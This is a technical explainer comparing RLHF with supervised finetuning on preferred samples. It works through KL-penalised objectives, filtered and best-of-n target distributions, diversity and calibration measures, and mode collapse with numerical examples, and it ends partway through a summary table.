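# Reinforcement learning from human feedback versus supervised finetuning on preferred samples: how each changes a language model's output distribution

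## What are the two ways of training on human ratings, and how is a model's output distribution measured?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and supervised finetuning on preferred samples both train a language model on people's judgements of its outputs. Both start from a model that can already write, and both make highly rated responses more likely. In preferred-sample finetuning, developers train the model to imitate the responses that raters scored highest. In RLHF, developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the human judgements, and then adjust the language model by trial and error so that its responses get higher scores from the reward model.

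Two models whose responses are equally good on average can differ in how varied those responses are and how well calibrated the models' probabilities are. Since 2022, researchers have disagreed about whether RLHF makes a model's responses less varied than supervised finetuning on preferred samples does. Much of the evidence comes from comparisons that use the same names for training data from different sources, so the exact training procedures and measurements matter.

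### A model's output distribution

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 32,000 of them in Meta's early Llama models). Given a prompt, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The software draws one token, appends it to the text and repeats the step until the response ends. The probability of a whole response is therefore a product, which Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, use as the starting point of their analysis:

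$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $T$ its length in tokens, $y_t$ its $t$-th token and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it. The model is $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ is the set of numerical parameters that training adjusts. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6 as the first token and then gives a full stop a probability of 0.5, the response "Paris." has probability $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$.

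A model's output distribution is the set of probabilities it assigns to all possible responses to a prompt. The number of possible responses grows exponentially with length, so researchers can't list them all and instead draw samples or look up the probabilities of particular texts. The samples also depend on a setting called temperature. At temperature 1 the software draws tokens with the model's own probabilities, while at lower temperatures it favours the likelier tokens more. The same model can therefore produce varied responses in one experiment and repetitive ones in another without any further training.

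Every change needs a baseline. The reference model is the model as it stood before the training step under discussion.

### Finetuning on preferred samples

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the procedure under the name of rejection sampling. Developers choose a set of prompts and draw several responses to each from the reference model, commonly 10 to 30 or more, at a temperature between 0.7 and 1.0. A reward model scores the responses (in some recipes people do this directly). The developers discard all but the best and finetune the model on what remains, with the same loss function that pretraining uses:

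$$L(\theta)=-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

$D$ is the set of kept prompt-response pairs and $|D|$ is the number of pairs. The formula gives the cross-entropy, which falls as the model gives higher probability to each successive token of the kept responses. It does not include the scores, so a response that scored just high enough to be kept counts as much as the best one. It also leaves out the discarded responses, which tend to lose probability because all probabilities must sum to one.

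Developers can select the highest-scoring response to each prompt, or the highest-scoring prompt-response pairs from the whole pool. In Lambert's example, with five prompts and four responses each, the five highest scores in the pool include two responses to the third prompt and none to the fifth, whose best response scored only 0.6. Selecting from the whole pool therefore also shifts training towards prompts that the model already answers well, or whose responses the reward model happens to score too high.

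Another option is a fixed threshold, which OpenAI used in the recipe it called FeedME. According to OpenAI's description, reproduced in *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023), the company finetuned text-davinci-002 on human-written demonstrations and on model samples that labellers had rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality. The description doesn't include the proportions of the two, so FeedME is preferred-sample finetuning with an unknown share of human writing.

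With a fixed number of draws per prompt, the method imitates best-of-n sampling, which draws $n$ responses and returns the one with the highest reward. Best-of-n sampling leaves the model's parameters unchanged and takes $n$ times as much compute for each answer. Finetuning on the winners distils the behaviour into the model, so that a single draw should resemble the best of many. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), the researchers collected 2,048 high-reward samples by best-of-32 selection, finetuned the current model on them, drew new samples from the resulting model, and repeated the process until the reward settled.

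Developers who repeat the cycle must decide what to carry over from one round to the next. *B-STaR* (2024) distinguishes three practices in training on problems whose answers a program can check. Rejection-sampling finetuning samples once from a finetuned model and trains on the correct responses. STaR and ReST-EM draw each round's samples from the latest model but reset the model before training on them. An online version keeps the latest parameters, along with the state of the optimiser and its learning-rate schedule.

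*SuperHF* (Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues, 2023) shortens each round to a single training step. The model generates a batch of, for example, 16 responses, trains for one step on the top-scoring ones, and then generates a new batch. The training data therefore come from very nearly the current model, as in RLHF. The loss is still supervised, but the model no longer imitates a fixed dataset.

### Supervised finetuning on other text

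Ordinary supervised finetuning uses the same loss, and papers often label any model trained with it "SFT", but training on text from another source is a different treatment. A model's own samples are responses it already gives with some frequency, whereas text written by people or by another model can include responses that the reference model would almost never produce. Finetuning on such text may narrow or widen the output distribution, depending on how varied the text is.

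*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024), the best-known study of diversity in this field, compares RLHF with supervised models that did not learn from their own preferred samples. For summarisation, the supervised model learned from about 120,000 Reddit posts with accompanying summaries. For instruction following, the study used a supervised model that other researchers had trained on the outputs of text-davinci-003. OpenAI had made text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning, so this supervised model imitates an RLHF model.

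Similar mixtures occur inside one model family. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta ran rejection sampling only on the largest version of its chat model, with 70 billion parameters, and finetuned both that version and the smaller ones on the selected responses. The smaller versions therefore learned from a stronger model's samples. Mukobi and colleagues trained a model they named FeedME on the preferred response from each of 49,516 pairs in an existing preference dataset. This is a much weaker filter than requiring a rating of 7 out of 7, because each response only had to be preferred to one alternative.

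### Reinforcement learning against a reward model

OpenAI's InstructGPT project gave RLHF its standard form, which *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes in three steps. First, labellers write demonstrations, and developers finetune GPT-3 on them. Second, labellers compare the model's outputs, and developers train a reward model to predict which output people prefer. Third, developers use reinforcement learning to finetune the supervised model so that its outputs get higher scores from the reward model. A typical RLHF model has therefore already gone through supervised finetuning, and the supervised model is the reference model for the reinforcement learning step.

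The comparisons need a statistical model that turns choices into scores. Most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the probability that a judge prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ as

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_1)-r_\phi(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $r_\phi(x,y)$ is the score of a response, $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters, and $\succ$ means "is preferred to". Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of one point gives 73 per cent, and a lead of two points 88 per cent. Only differences matter: a constant added to every score for a prompt changes no prediction.

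The reward model is usually a copy of a language model whose final layer outputs one number. Developers fit it by minimising $-\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c)-r_\phi(x,y_r)\big)$ over the collected pairs, where $y_c$ is the response the labeller chose and $y_r$ is the one they rejected. Kirk and colleagues fitted their summarisation reward model to roughly 64,000 human comparisons. Once fitted, the reward model can score any response to any prompt, including ones no person has seen.

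Training then runs as a loop. The current model writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm changes the parameters to raise the expected score $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r_\phi(x,y)]$, where $\mathbb{E}$ means an average and $y\sim\pi_\theta$ means that the responses come from the current model. An expected score is a sum over responses of probability times reward, and the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. From these two facts follows the policy gradient ("policy" being the reinforcement learning term for the model that acts):

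$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\big(r_\phi(x,y)-b(x)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big]$$

$J$ is the expected score, and $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes response $y$ more likely. The baseline $b(x)$ is a typical score for the prompt. Subtracting it leaves the average gradient unchanged and makes the estimate less noisy.

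Suppose the model draws four responses with scores 2, 1, 1 and 0, and the baseline for each is the average score of the other three. Subtracting the baselines from the scores gives weights of +1.33, 0, 0 and −1.33. The update makes the best response more likely and the worst less likely, but doesn't directly change the probabilities of the middle two. Finetuning on the best of the four would make that response more likely without directly targeting the other three.

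InstructGPT and most early RLHF systems used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which extends this formula. PPO takes several steps on each batch of samples and removes the incentive to change a probability by more than a set ratio within one update. It also trains another network, called a value function, to estimate the remaining reward at each token, so that tokens in the same response can receive different weights.

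A reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement, and a language model can drift into odd text that scores well. Developers therefore charge the model for moving away from the reference model:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r_\phi(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Here $D$ is the set of training prompts and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model. The average of the logarithm is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, so the term is called the KL penalty, and $\beta$ sets its strength. If a response has become twenty times as likely as it was under the reference model, the logarithm is about 3.0. At $\beta=0.05$, the value in Kirk and colleagues' experiments, the penalty then subtracts 0.15 from the reward. The optimal solution multiplies each response's reference probability by $\exp(r_\phi/\beta)$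 and rescales. Lambert notes that developers often weaken or drop the penalty when the reward comes from checking a mathematical answer or running code.

Released models often combine the two methods. Meta used only rejection sampling for the early versions of Llama 2's chat model, and later applied PPO on top of the rejection-sampling checkpoint. Meta called both methods "RLHF fine-tuning", so readers can't tell from that label alone which one a model was trained with.

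### Divergence and entropy

The KL divergence compares two distributions, and its value depends on which of them supplies the samples. With $p$ for a target distribution and $\pi_\theta$ for the model, the two directions are

$$\text{forward: }\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[\log\frac{p(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)}\right],\qquad \text{reverse: }\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{p(y)}\right]$$

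Both KL divergences are zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose the target gives two good answers, A and B, probability 0.5 each. A model that gives A 0.9 and B 0.1 has a forward KL of 0.74 bits and a reverse KL of 0.53 bits. At 0.99 and 0.01, the forward KL is 2.33 bits and the reverse KL is 0.92 bits. As the model's probability for B approaches zero, the forward KL grows without limit, because half of the target's samples are B and the model assigns them ever lower probability. The reverse KL never exceeds 1 bit, because it averages over the model's own samples, which rarely include B.

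Cross-entropy finetuning minimises the forward KL from the training data to the model, up to a constant that does not depend on the parameters, as Chaudhari and colleagues show for pretraining. The KL penalty in RLHF is a reverse KL because it averages over the model's own samples, with the reference model as the target. Mukobi and colleagues' supervised method also penalises moving away from the starting model, but it uses the forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, so "KL penalty" can refer to different quantities in different papers.

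Entropy measures the spread of a single distribution. For whole responses to a prompt it is

$$H(\pi_\theta\mid x)=-\sum_{y}\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\log_2\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

in bits, and a choice among $2^k$ equally likely responses has an entropy of $k$ bits. Researchers more often report token entropy: the same formula for the choice of the next token, averaged over positions in sampled text. The two are linked, since the entropy of a response equals the expected sum of the token entropies along the way. Longer responses thus tend to have higher total entropy even when each token is quite predictable, and a change in length between two models can pass for a change in spread.

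Neither entropy per response nor entropy per token measures whether responses differ in substance. For example, two models might each recommend a city for a weekend trip in 16 tokens. The first always recommends Paris, but at four points in the sentence it picks evenly between two synonyms ("suggest" or "recommend", "lovely" or "beautiful"). That makes 16 equally likely sentences, so its entropy is 4 bits per response, or 0.25 bits per token. The second uses one fixed sentence and fills in Paris, Lisbon, Vienna or Prague with equal probability, so its entropy is 2 bits per response, or 0.125 bits per token. The first model has twice the entropy even though it always gives the same advice. Entropy can instead be computed over cities, after adding up the probabilities of all sentences that recommend the same one, which gives 0 bits for the first model and 2 bits for the second.

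### Measures of diversity

Measures computed from the sampled texts themselves are meant to close this gap, and Kirk and colleagues use three. The first, distinct n-grams, counts the different sequences of one to five consecutive tokens in a set of responses, with a correction because short responses would otherwise look more varied than they are. It measures variety in wording, so the Paris model's synonyms would raise its score. The second, embedding distance, uses a network called Sentence-BERT to turn each text into a vector, placing texts of similar meaning close together. The score is one minus the average cosine similarity between vectors, so synonyms should change it little.

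Entailment-based diversity uses a classifier that judges whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. A set of sentences scores higher when the classifier finds more contradictions and fewer implications among them. This measure suits factual or argumentative answers better than fiction, because two completely different stories may not contradict each other. Kirk and colleagues chose these three measures because earlier research had found that they agree well with human judgements of diversity.

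The Vendi score turns a table of similarities into an effective number of distinct responses. For $n$ responses, let $K$ be the $n\times n$ matrix of their pairwise similarities, with 1 for identical texts and 0 for wholly unlike ones, and let $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$ be the eigenvalues of $K/n$, which sum to one. The score is

$$\mathrm{Vendi}=\exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\Big)$$

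Four identical responses score 1, two pairs of duplicates score 2, and four completely different responses score 4. The score depends on how similarity is measured. The Paris model would score well above 1 if similarity were based on wording, but exactly 1 if it were based on which city the response names.

The result of each of these measures depends on which set of texts it is applied to. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 responses at temperature 1 for each of 500 inputs. For per-input diversity, they scored each set of 16 and averaged the results. For across-input diversity, they took the first response to every input and scored those 500 together. A model that always answers a given question the same way, but answers different questions differently, has no per-input diversity but can have high across-input diversity. Opening every answer with the same stock phrases lowers both.

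### Calibration

Where a question has one right answer, the output distribution also expresses a degree of confidence, and researchers can check that confidence against the facts. A model is well calibrated if, among the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.7, about 70 per cent are right. On multiple-choice tests they usually read the confidence from the probability of the answer letter. The expected calibration error (ECE) summarises the mismatch: sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the absolute gap between average confidence and share correct in each bin, and average the gaps, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers. For an invented set of 100 answers:

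| Average confidence | Answers | Share correct | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.60 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.70 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.80 | 20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.95 | 40 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

The weighted gaps sum to an ECE of 0.13. Most of it comes from the last line, where the model's confidence is nearly 1 but a quarter of its answers are wrong. ECE depends somewhat on how the researcher draws the bins, and a low value doesn't prove that a model has knowledge. This model gets 66 of the 100 answers right. If it had given every answer a confidence of 0.66, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence would no longer help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones.

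## Which output distribution does each method aim at?

A training method's target is the optimum of its objective, the output distribution a model would have if training succeeded completely. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, separate the choice of target from the procedure for approximating it, because developers can choose a target that doesn't capture what people want, or a training run can miss a target that does. Real models miss their targets in ways that depend on the algorithm, but the targets follow exactly from the reference model, the scores and the rule for using them.

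A small example from *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) makes the targets easy to compare. Its reference model can give only five responses to a prompt, A to E, with probabilities 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25. A, B and C are good, while D and E are bad, so the model gives a good response half the time. The distribution's entropy is 1.57 nats (the unit for natural logarithms; one nat is about 1.44 bits).

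### Keeping every response above a threshold

Suppose developers draw many responses to a prompt, keep those that score at least $\Phi$ and finetune the model on them. Each acceptable response appears in the kept set in proportion to how often the reference model writes it. If $w(x)$ is the share of draws that pass, the kept responses follow the filtered distribution:

$$p_{\mathrm{filt}}(y\mid x)=\begin{cases}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)/w(x) & \text{if } r(x,y)\ge\Phi\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

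In the example $w=0.5$, so filtering doubles the probabilities of the good responses and gives (0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0).

Finetuning on preferred samples minimises the forward KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\mathrm{filt}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which reaches zero when the model $\pi_\theta$ matches the filtered distribution $p_{\mathrm{filt}}$. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) interpret STaR and similar algorithms as filtering samples to approximate a target distribution that favours high-reward responses, then finetuning to minimise the forward KL to that target.

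Filtering leaves the odds among acceptable responses alone. B is 2.2 times as likely as A both before and after. Dymetman proves a stronger statement, that of all distributions containing only good responses, the filtered one has the smallest KL divergence from the reference model. The reason is short. On good responses $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}=w\,p_{\mathrm{filt}}$, so any distribution $q$ over good responses satisfies

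$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{filt}})+\log\frac{1}{w}$$

and the right-hand side is smallest when $q=p_{\mathrm{filt}}$. In the example the remaining cost is $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats.

A system can produce the same distribution without any training by drawing responses until one passes. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) shows that this takes $1/w$ draws on average and that the result beats a fresh draw from the reference model with probability $1-w/2$, counting a tie as half a win. For the five responses, that means two draws on average and a win rate of 0.75.

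Selecting the highest-scoring prompt-response pairs from a large pool is also filtering, with one threshold for all prompts. Each prompt then contributes to training in proportion to its $w(x)$.

### Keeping the best of n draws

Many developers instead keep the top-scoring response among $n$ draws for each prompt, and the target then depends on how the responses rank. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that one draw from the reference model scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. The winner scores no higher than $y$ only if all $n$ draws do, which happens with probability $F(y)^n$. Subtracting the cases in which every draw scores strictly lower leaves the probability that $y$ itself wins, as Beirami and colleagues derive for responses with distinct scores:

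$$\pi^{(n)}(y\mid x)=F(y\mid x)^n-F^-(y\mid x)^n$$

If responses A to E have scores 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0 and 0, one draw is bad (D or E) with probability 0.50, C or worse with probability 0.68, and B or worse with probability 0.90. With $n=4$, the probabilities that all four draws meet each of these conditions are the fourth powers, 0.06, 0.21 and 0.66. The winner is therefore A with probability 0.34, B with 0.44, C with 0.15, and D or E with 0.06. D and E tie, so a random choice between them splits the 0.06 equally.

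At $n=16$, a typical number of draws, A rises to 0.81 and B falls to 0.18. Best-of-n sampling can't multiply any response's probability by more than $n$, since a response can be selected only if it is among the $n$ draws. A response that the reference model produces once in a million draws stays rare in the best-of-16 distribution, however high its score.

Researchers often want to know how far the best-of-n distribution lies from the reference model, and a simple calculation answers this when no single response has much probability. Describe each response by its percentile $u$, the share of draws it beats. Under the reference model $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and the highest of $n$ uniform numbers has density $n u^{n-1}$. The KL divergence is then

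$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

The chance that a best-of-$n$ sample beats a fresh reference draw is the average of $u$, which is $n/(n+1)$. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) proves both results for this continuous case. For $n=16$, the KL divergence is 1.84 nats and the win rate is 94 per cent.

Many papers used $\log n-(n-1)/n$ as the exact divergence of the best-of-n distribution from the reference, but Beirami and colleagues showed that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. The error is small when the $n$ draws are unlikely to repeat a response, as with most long answers. It is larger for prompts such as "What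 is the capital of France?", where the bound was already loose at about 20 draws. In the five-response example at $n=4$, the formula gives 0.64 nats and the true value is 0.58. The win rate is 0.78, just below the limit of 0.80.

### The optimum of KL-penalised RLHF

For one prompt, the objective of KL-penalised RLHF is

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

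Its optimum is called the tilted distribution:

$$p_\beta(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Korbak and colleagues show that maximising $J$ is the same as minimising the reverse KL divergence from the model to this distribution. Their appendix sets $\beta$ to 1, while Dymetman and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) keep it in the proof. Write out the reverse KL and substitute the definition of $p_\beta$:

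$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p_\beta)&=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}+\log Z(x)\right]\\&=\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]+\log Z(x)\\&=\log Z(x)-\frac{J(\pi)}{\beta}\end{aligned}$$

$Z(x)$ doesn't depend on the model being trained, so whatever raises $J$ lowers the divergence. The divergence is zero only when $\pi=p_\beta$, so the tilted distribution is the unique optimum. Dymetman adds that the equivalence still holds when a model can represent only some distributions, so the best available model is the one with the smallest reverse KL to $p_\beta$. This divergence from $p_\beta$ is separate from the KL penalty, which measures the distance to the reference model.

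The effect of the tilt depends on the scores. If A, B and C each earn a reward of 1 and D and E earn 0, the tilted distribution at $\beta=0.5$ multiplies the probabilities of A, B and C by $e^2\approx 7.4$ before rescaling. Together they then have 0.88 of the probability, split in the reference proportions. With the graded scores 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8 and a smaller $\beta$ of 0.1, the target is about (0.49, 0.39, 0.12, 0, 0).

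The proof assumes a penalty on the probability of the whole response, as in InstructGPT. Newer algorithms often use a different penalty. GRPO, a PPO variant widely used to train on checkable answers, penalises each token separately, and *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) explains that its usual estimate of the penalty has the gradient of a forward KL. The tilted distribution therefore describes GRPO's target only loosely. For a forward KL penalty on whole responses, GX-Chen and colleagues derive the optimum as $\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)/(\Lambda-r(y))$, with the constant $\Lambda$ chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. At $\beta=0.1$ the graded example then gives about (0.68, 0.19, 0.08, 0.02, 0.02). This distribution has the same entropy as the tilted distribution at this $\beta$, 0.97 nats, but puts more probability on both the best response and the bad ones.

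### The penalty as a Bayesian update

Korbak and colleagues interpret the tilted distribution as a Bayesian posterior. The reference model is the prior, which gives the probability of each text before any evidence about its quality, and the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is the likelihood. For example, if the reward is the log probability that a text is inoffensive and $\beta=1$, the tilted distribution is exactly the reference model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

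If the judgement is a plain yes or no, the likelihood is 1 for acceptable texts and 0 for the rest, and the posterior is the filtered distribution. Preferred-sample finetuning with a threshold and KL-penalised RLHF can therefore both aim at an updated version of the reference model. They differ in how the developers express the evidence. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a strong KL penalty gives a modest update, and a weak one corresponds to treating the evidence as close to certain.

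On the Bradley-Terry scale, a one-point lead means the odds that a judge prefers the higher-scoring response are $e$ to 1, or about 2.7 to 1. At $\beta=1$, the tilted distribution multiplies the reference odds of the two responses by the same factor. At $\beta=0.05$, the value in Kirk and colleagues' experiments, unscaled scores would multiply the odds by $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million. A Bayesian would make that update after twenty independent repetitions of the same evidence, but the raters supplied it only once. Only the ratio of reward to $\beta$ matters, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$. Readers can therefore infer little about the target from $\beta$ unless the paper also reports the scale of the rewards.

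Korbak and colleagues argue that the Bayesian reading explains how KL-penalised RLHF keeps the original model's fluency and diversity. This reading does explain why the optimum isn't a single response. But how much diversity the optimum retains depends on $\beta$, and the penalties developers use in practice can be weak enough to leave very little.

### Reward gaps and reference odds

GX-Chen and colleagues measure this by comparing two responses at a time. Dividing their tilted probabilities cancels $Z$ and leaves

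$$\log\frac{p_\beta(y_1)}{p_\beta(y_2)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}+\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

The probability ratio between two responses therefore grows exponentially with the difference in their rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example with $\beta=0.001$, which they describe as a common setting. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, the better one becomes $e^{100}$ times as likely as the other, a factor above $10^{43}$. In the five-response example, lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.02 changes the target probabilities of A, B and C from (0.49, 0.39, 0.12) to (0.985, 0.015, 0.000), so B almost disappears even though it scored 0.9 out of 1.0.

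The formula also predicts when a rarer response with a higher reward becomes more likely than a more common one. A is 2.2 times less likely than B under the reference model, but its reward is 0.1 higher. The two are equally likely in the target when $\beta=0.1/\log 2.2\approx 0.127$, and A is more likely when $\beta$ is smaller. GX-Chen and colleagues tested a prediction of this kind in a small simulation with two groups of high-reward outputs. The formula predicted that the more likely group would change at $\beta\approx 0.132$, and in the trained model it changed between $\beta=0.15$ and $\beta=0.10$.

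When two responses have equal rewards, the second term is zero and their odds stay the same as under the reference model, whatever the value of $\beta$. This is usual with verifiable rewards, where every correct answer gets a reward of 1. If the reference model is 49 times as likely to produce one correct solution as another, the ratio in the target distribution is also 49 to 1, and weakening the penalty doesn't change it.

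GX-Chen and colleagues count both effects as mode collapse by design, because they call a target multimodal only if every high-reward response has a high probability. They also propose a modified reward to achieve this. By their definition, filtering causes mode collapse too, since it preserves the same 49 to 1 ratio. By contrast, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, explicitly target the filtered distribution for the sake of diversity, because it removes wrong answers and preserves the relative probabilities of the correct ones.

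Nobody disputes the algebra, but there is disagreement about the baseline. GX-Chen and colleagues compare the target with equal coverage of all good answers, while Kruszewski and colleagues compare it with the reference model's own mixture. The reference model is the more useful baseline for identifying what training changes. If a target keeps the reference odds, its narrowness comes from earlier training. The exponential effect of reward gaps, however, creates new narrowness that results from the reward and the penalty strength.

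### Weak penalties and no penalty

Without a KL penalty, the objective is the expected reward, and a model maximises it by producing only responses with the top score. If a single response has the highest score, the optimum gives it probability 1. Korbak and colleagues stress that this would happen even with perfect exploration and a reward that captured human preferences exactly. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also identifies the expected reward as the source of the pressure to collapse, which the KL term only counteracts.

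Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to preserve the distribution even in tasks such as translation, where they accept that there is a case for needing only a single best response. Researchers can use the distribution to measure a model's uncertainty, and methods that combine many samples can do better than the model's single most likely output, which is often poor.

With several top-scoring responses, the optimum is no longer unique. Suppose A, B and C each earn a reward of 1. A model that always answers A has an expected reward of 1. So does a model that picks each of the three a third of the time, or one that matches the filtered distribution. As Dymetman puts it, the objective is completely flat over all such distributions. The expected reward is the same whether the model is varied or repetitive, so the outcome depends on the starting point and the course of training.

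Even a tiny penalty breaks the tie. At $\beta=0.01$ the filtered distribution has an objective value of 0.993, just ahead of the equal mixture at 0.9925, while always answering A gives 0.977. Dymetman proves that with 0/1 rewards the tilted distribution tends to the filtered distribution as $\beta$ approaches zero. The share of good responses in the target is

$$\mu=\frac{w\,e^{1/\beta}}{1-w+w\,e^{1/\beta}}$$

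In the example it is 0.88 at $\beta=0.5$ and 0.993 at $\beta=0.2$, and B remains 2.2 times as likely as A throughout. Setting $\beta$ to zero from the start removes the tie-breaker, so the limit as $\beta$ approaches zero differs from having no penalty.

The formula for $\mu$ also shows how much the effect of $\beta$ depends on the reference model. Dymetman calculates that a target with 90 per cent good responses requires $\beta=0.45$ if half of the reference model's responses are good and $\beta=0.23$ if a tenth are. Developers normally use one $\beta$ for all prompts, so the selection they apply varies from prompt to prompt. At $\beta=0.5$, a prompt on which 10 per cent of reference responses are good has a target with 45 per cent good responses.

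A reward model trained on human preferences rarely gives two different responses exactly the same score, so as the penalty weakens, the tilted distribution tends to the single highest-scoring response. With the graded scores, it tends to A alone, although B and C are also good. The filtered distribution is the weak-penalty limit of reinforcement learning only when all acceptable responses get the same reward.

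### Ranks and scores

Best-of-n selection also produces a tilted distribution when no single response has much probability. The density $n u^{n-1}$ equals $n\,e^{(n-1)\log u}$, so the reward is the logarithm of the percentile $u$ and $\beta$ is $1/(n-1)$. The distribution therefore depends only on the order of the scores.

At $\beta=0.1$, raising A's score from 1.0 to 10 would put nearly all of the tilted distribution's probability on A. Narrowing the scores of A, B and C to 1.00, 0.99 and 0.98 would instead make the tilted distribution (0.22, 0.45, 0.33), close to the filtered one. Neither change would affect the best-of-4 distribution. If a reward model gives one odd response an extreme score, that response can therefore dominate RLHF's target far more easily than it can dominate the target of best-of-n finetuning.

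With 0/1 rewards this difference disappears. If best-of-n selection breaks ties at random, it also keeps the reference odds among good responses and changes only the share of bad ones. In the example, best-of-4 leaves 6 per cent bad responses, as does the tilted distribution at $\beta=0.37$.

*Sample, Don't Search* (2025) compares tilting with best-of-n selection when scores follow a normal distribution. Tilting raises the average score by $\sigma^2/\beta$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores, without changing their spread. Best-of-n selection raises scores much more slowly and narrows their spread as $n$ grows. By the paper's formula, the most common score among best-of-1,000 winners is about 3.1 standard deviations above the reference average. If $\sigma=1$, the tilted target at $\beta=0.05$ is 20 standard deviations above it. Real scores don't follow a normal curve that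 far out, but the gap indicates how much more strongly a weakly penalised objective selects for high scores than best-of-n does with any practical number of draws.

Different distributions can also have similar averages. Beirami and colleagues plotted all three families of targets for a model with three outputs of probability 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, using the percentile as the reward for tilting. The families followed clearly different paths through the space of possible distributions, but the best-of-n and tilted targets had almost the same win rate at any given KL divergence. The threshold rule did somewhat worse than both. A plot of win rate against KL divergence therefore can't show that two models have the same variety of responses. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) does cite an earlier proof that best-of-n sampling and KL-constrained reinforcement learning become equivalent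 in an asymptotic limit.

### How narrow the targets are

The table gives the targets for the five responses. All tilted rows except the one marked 0/1 use the graded scores.

| Target | A | B | C | D and E together | Entropy (nats) | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 1.57 | 0 |
| Filtered | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0 | 1.05 | 0.69 |
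| Best of 4 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 1.23 | 0.58 |
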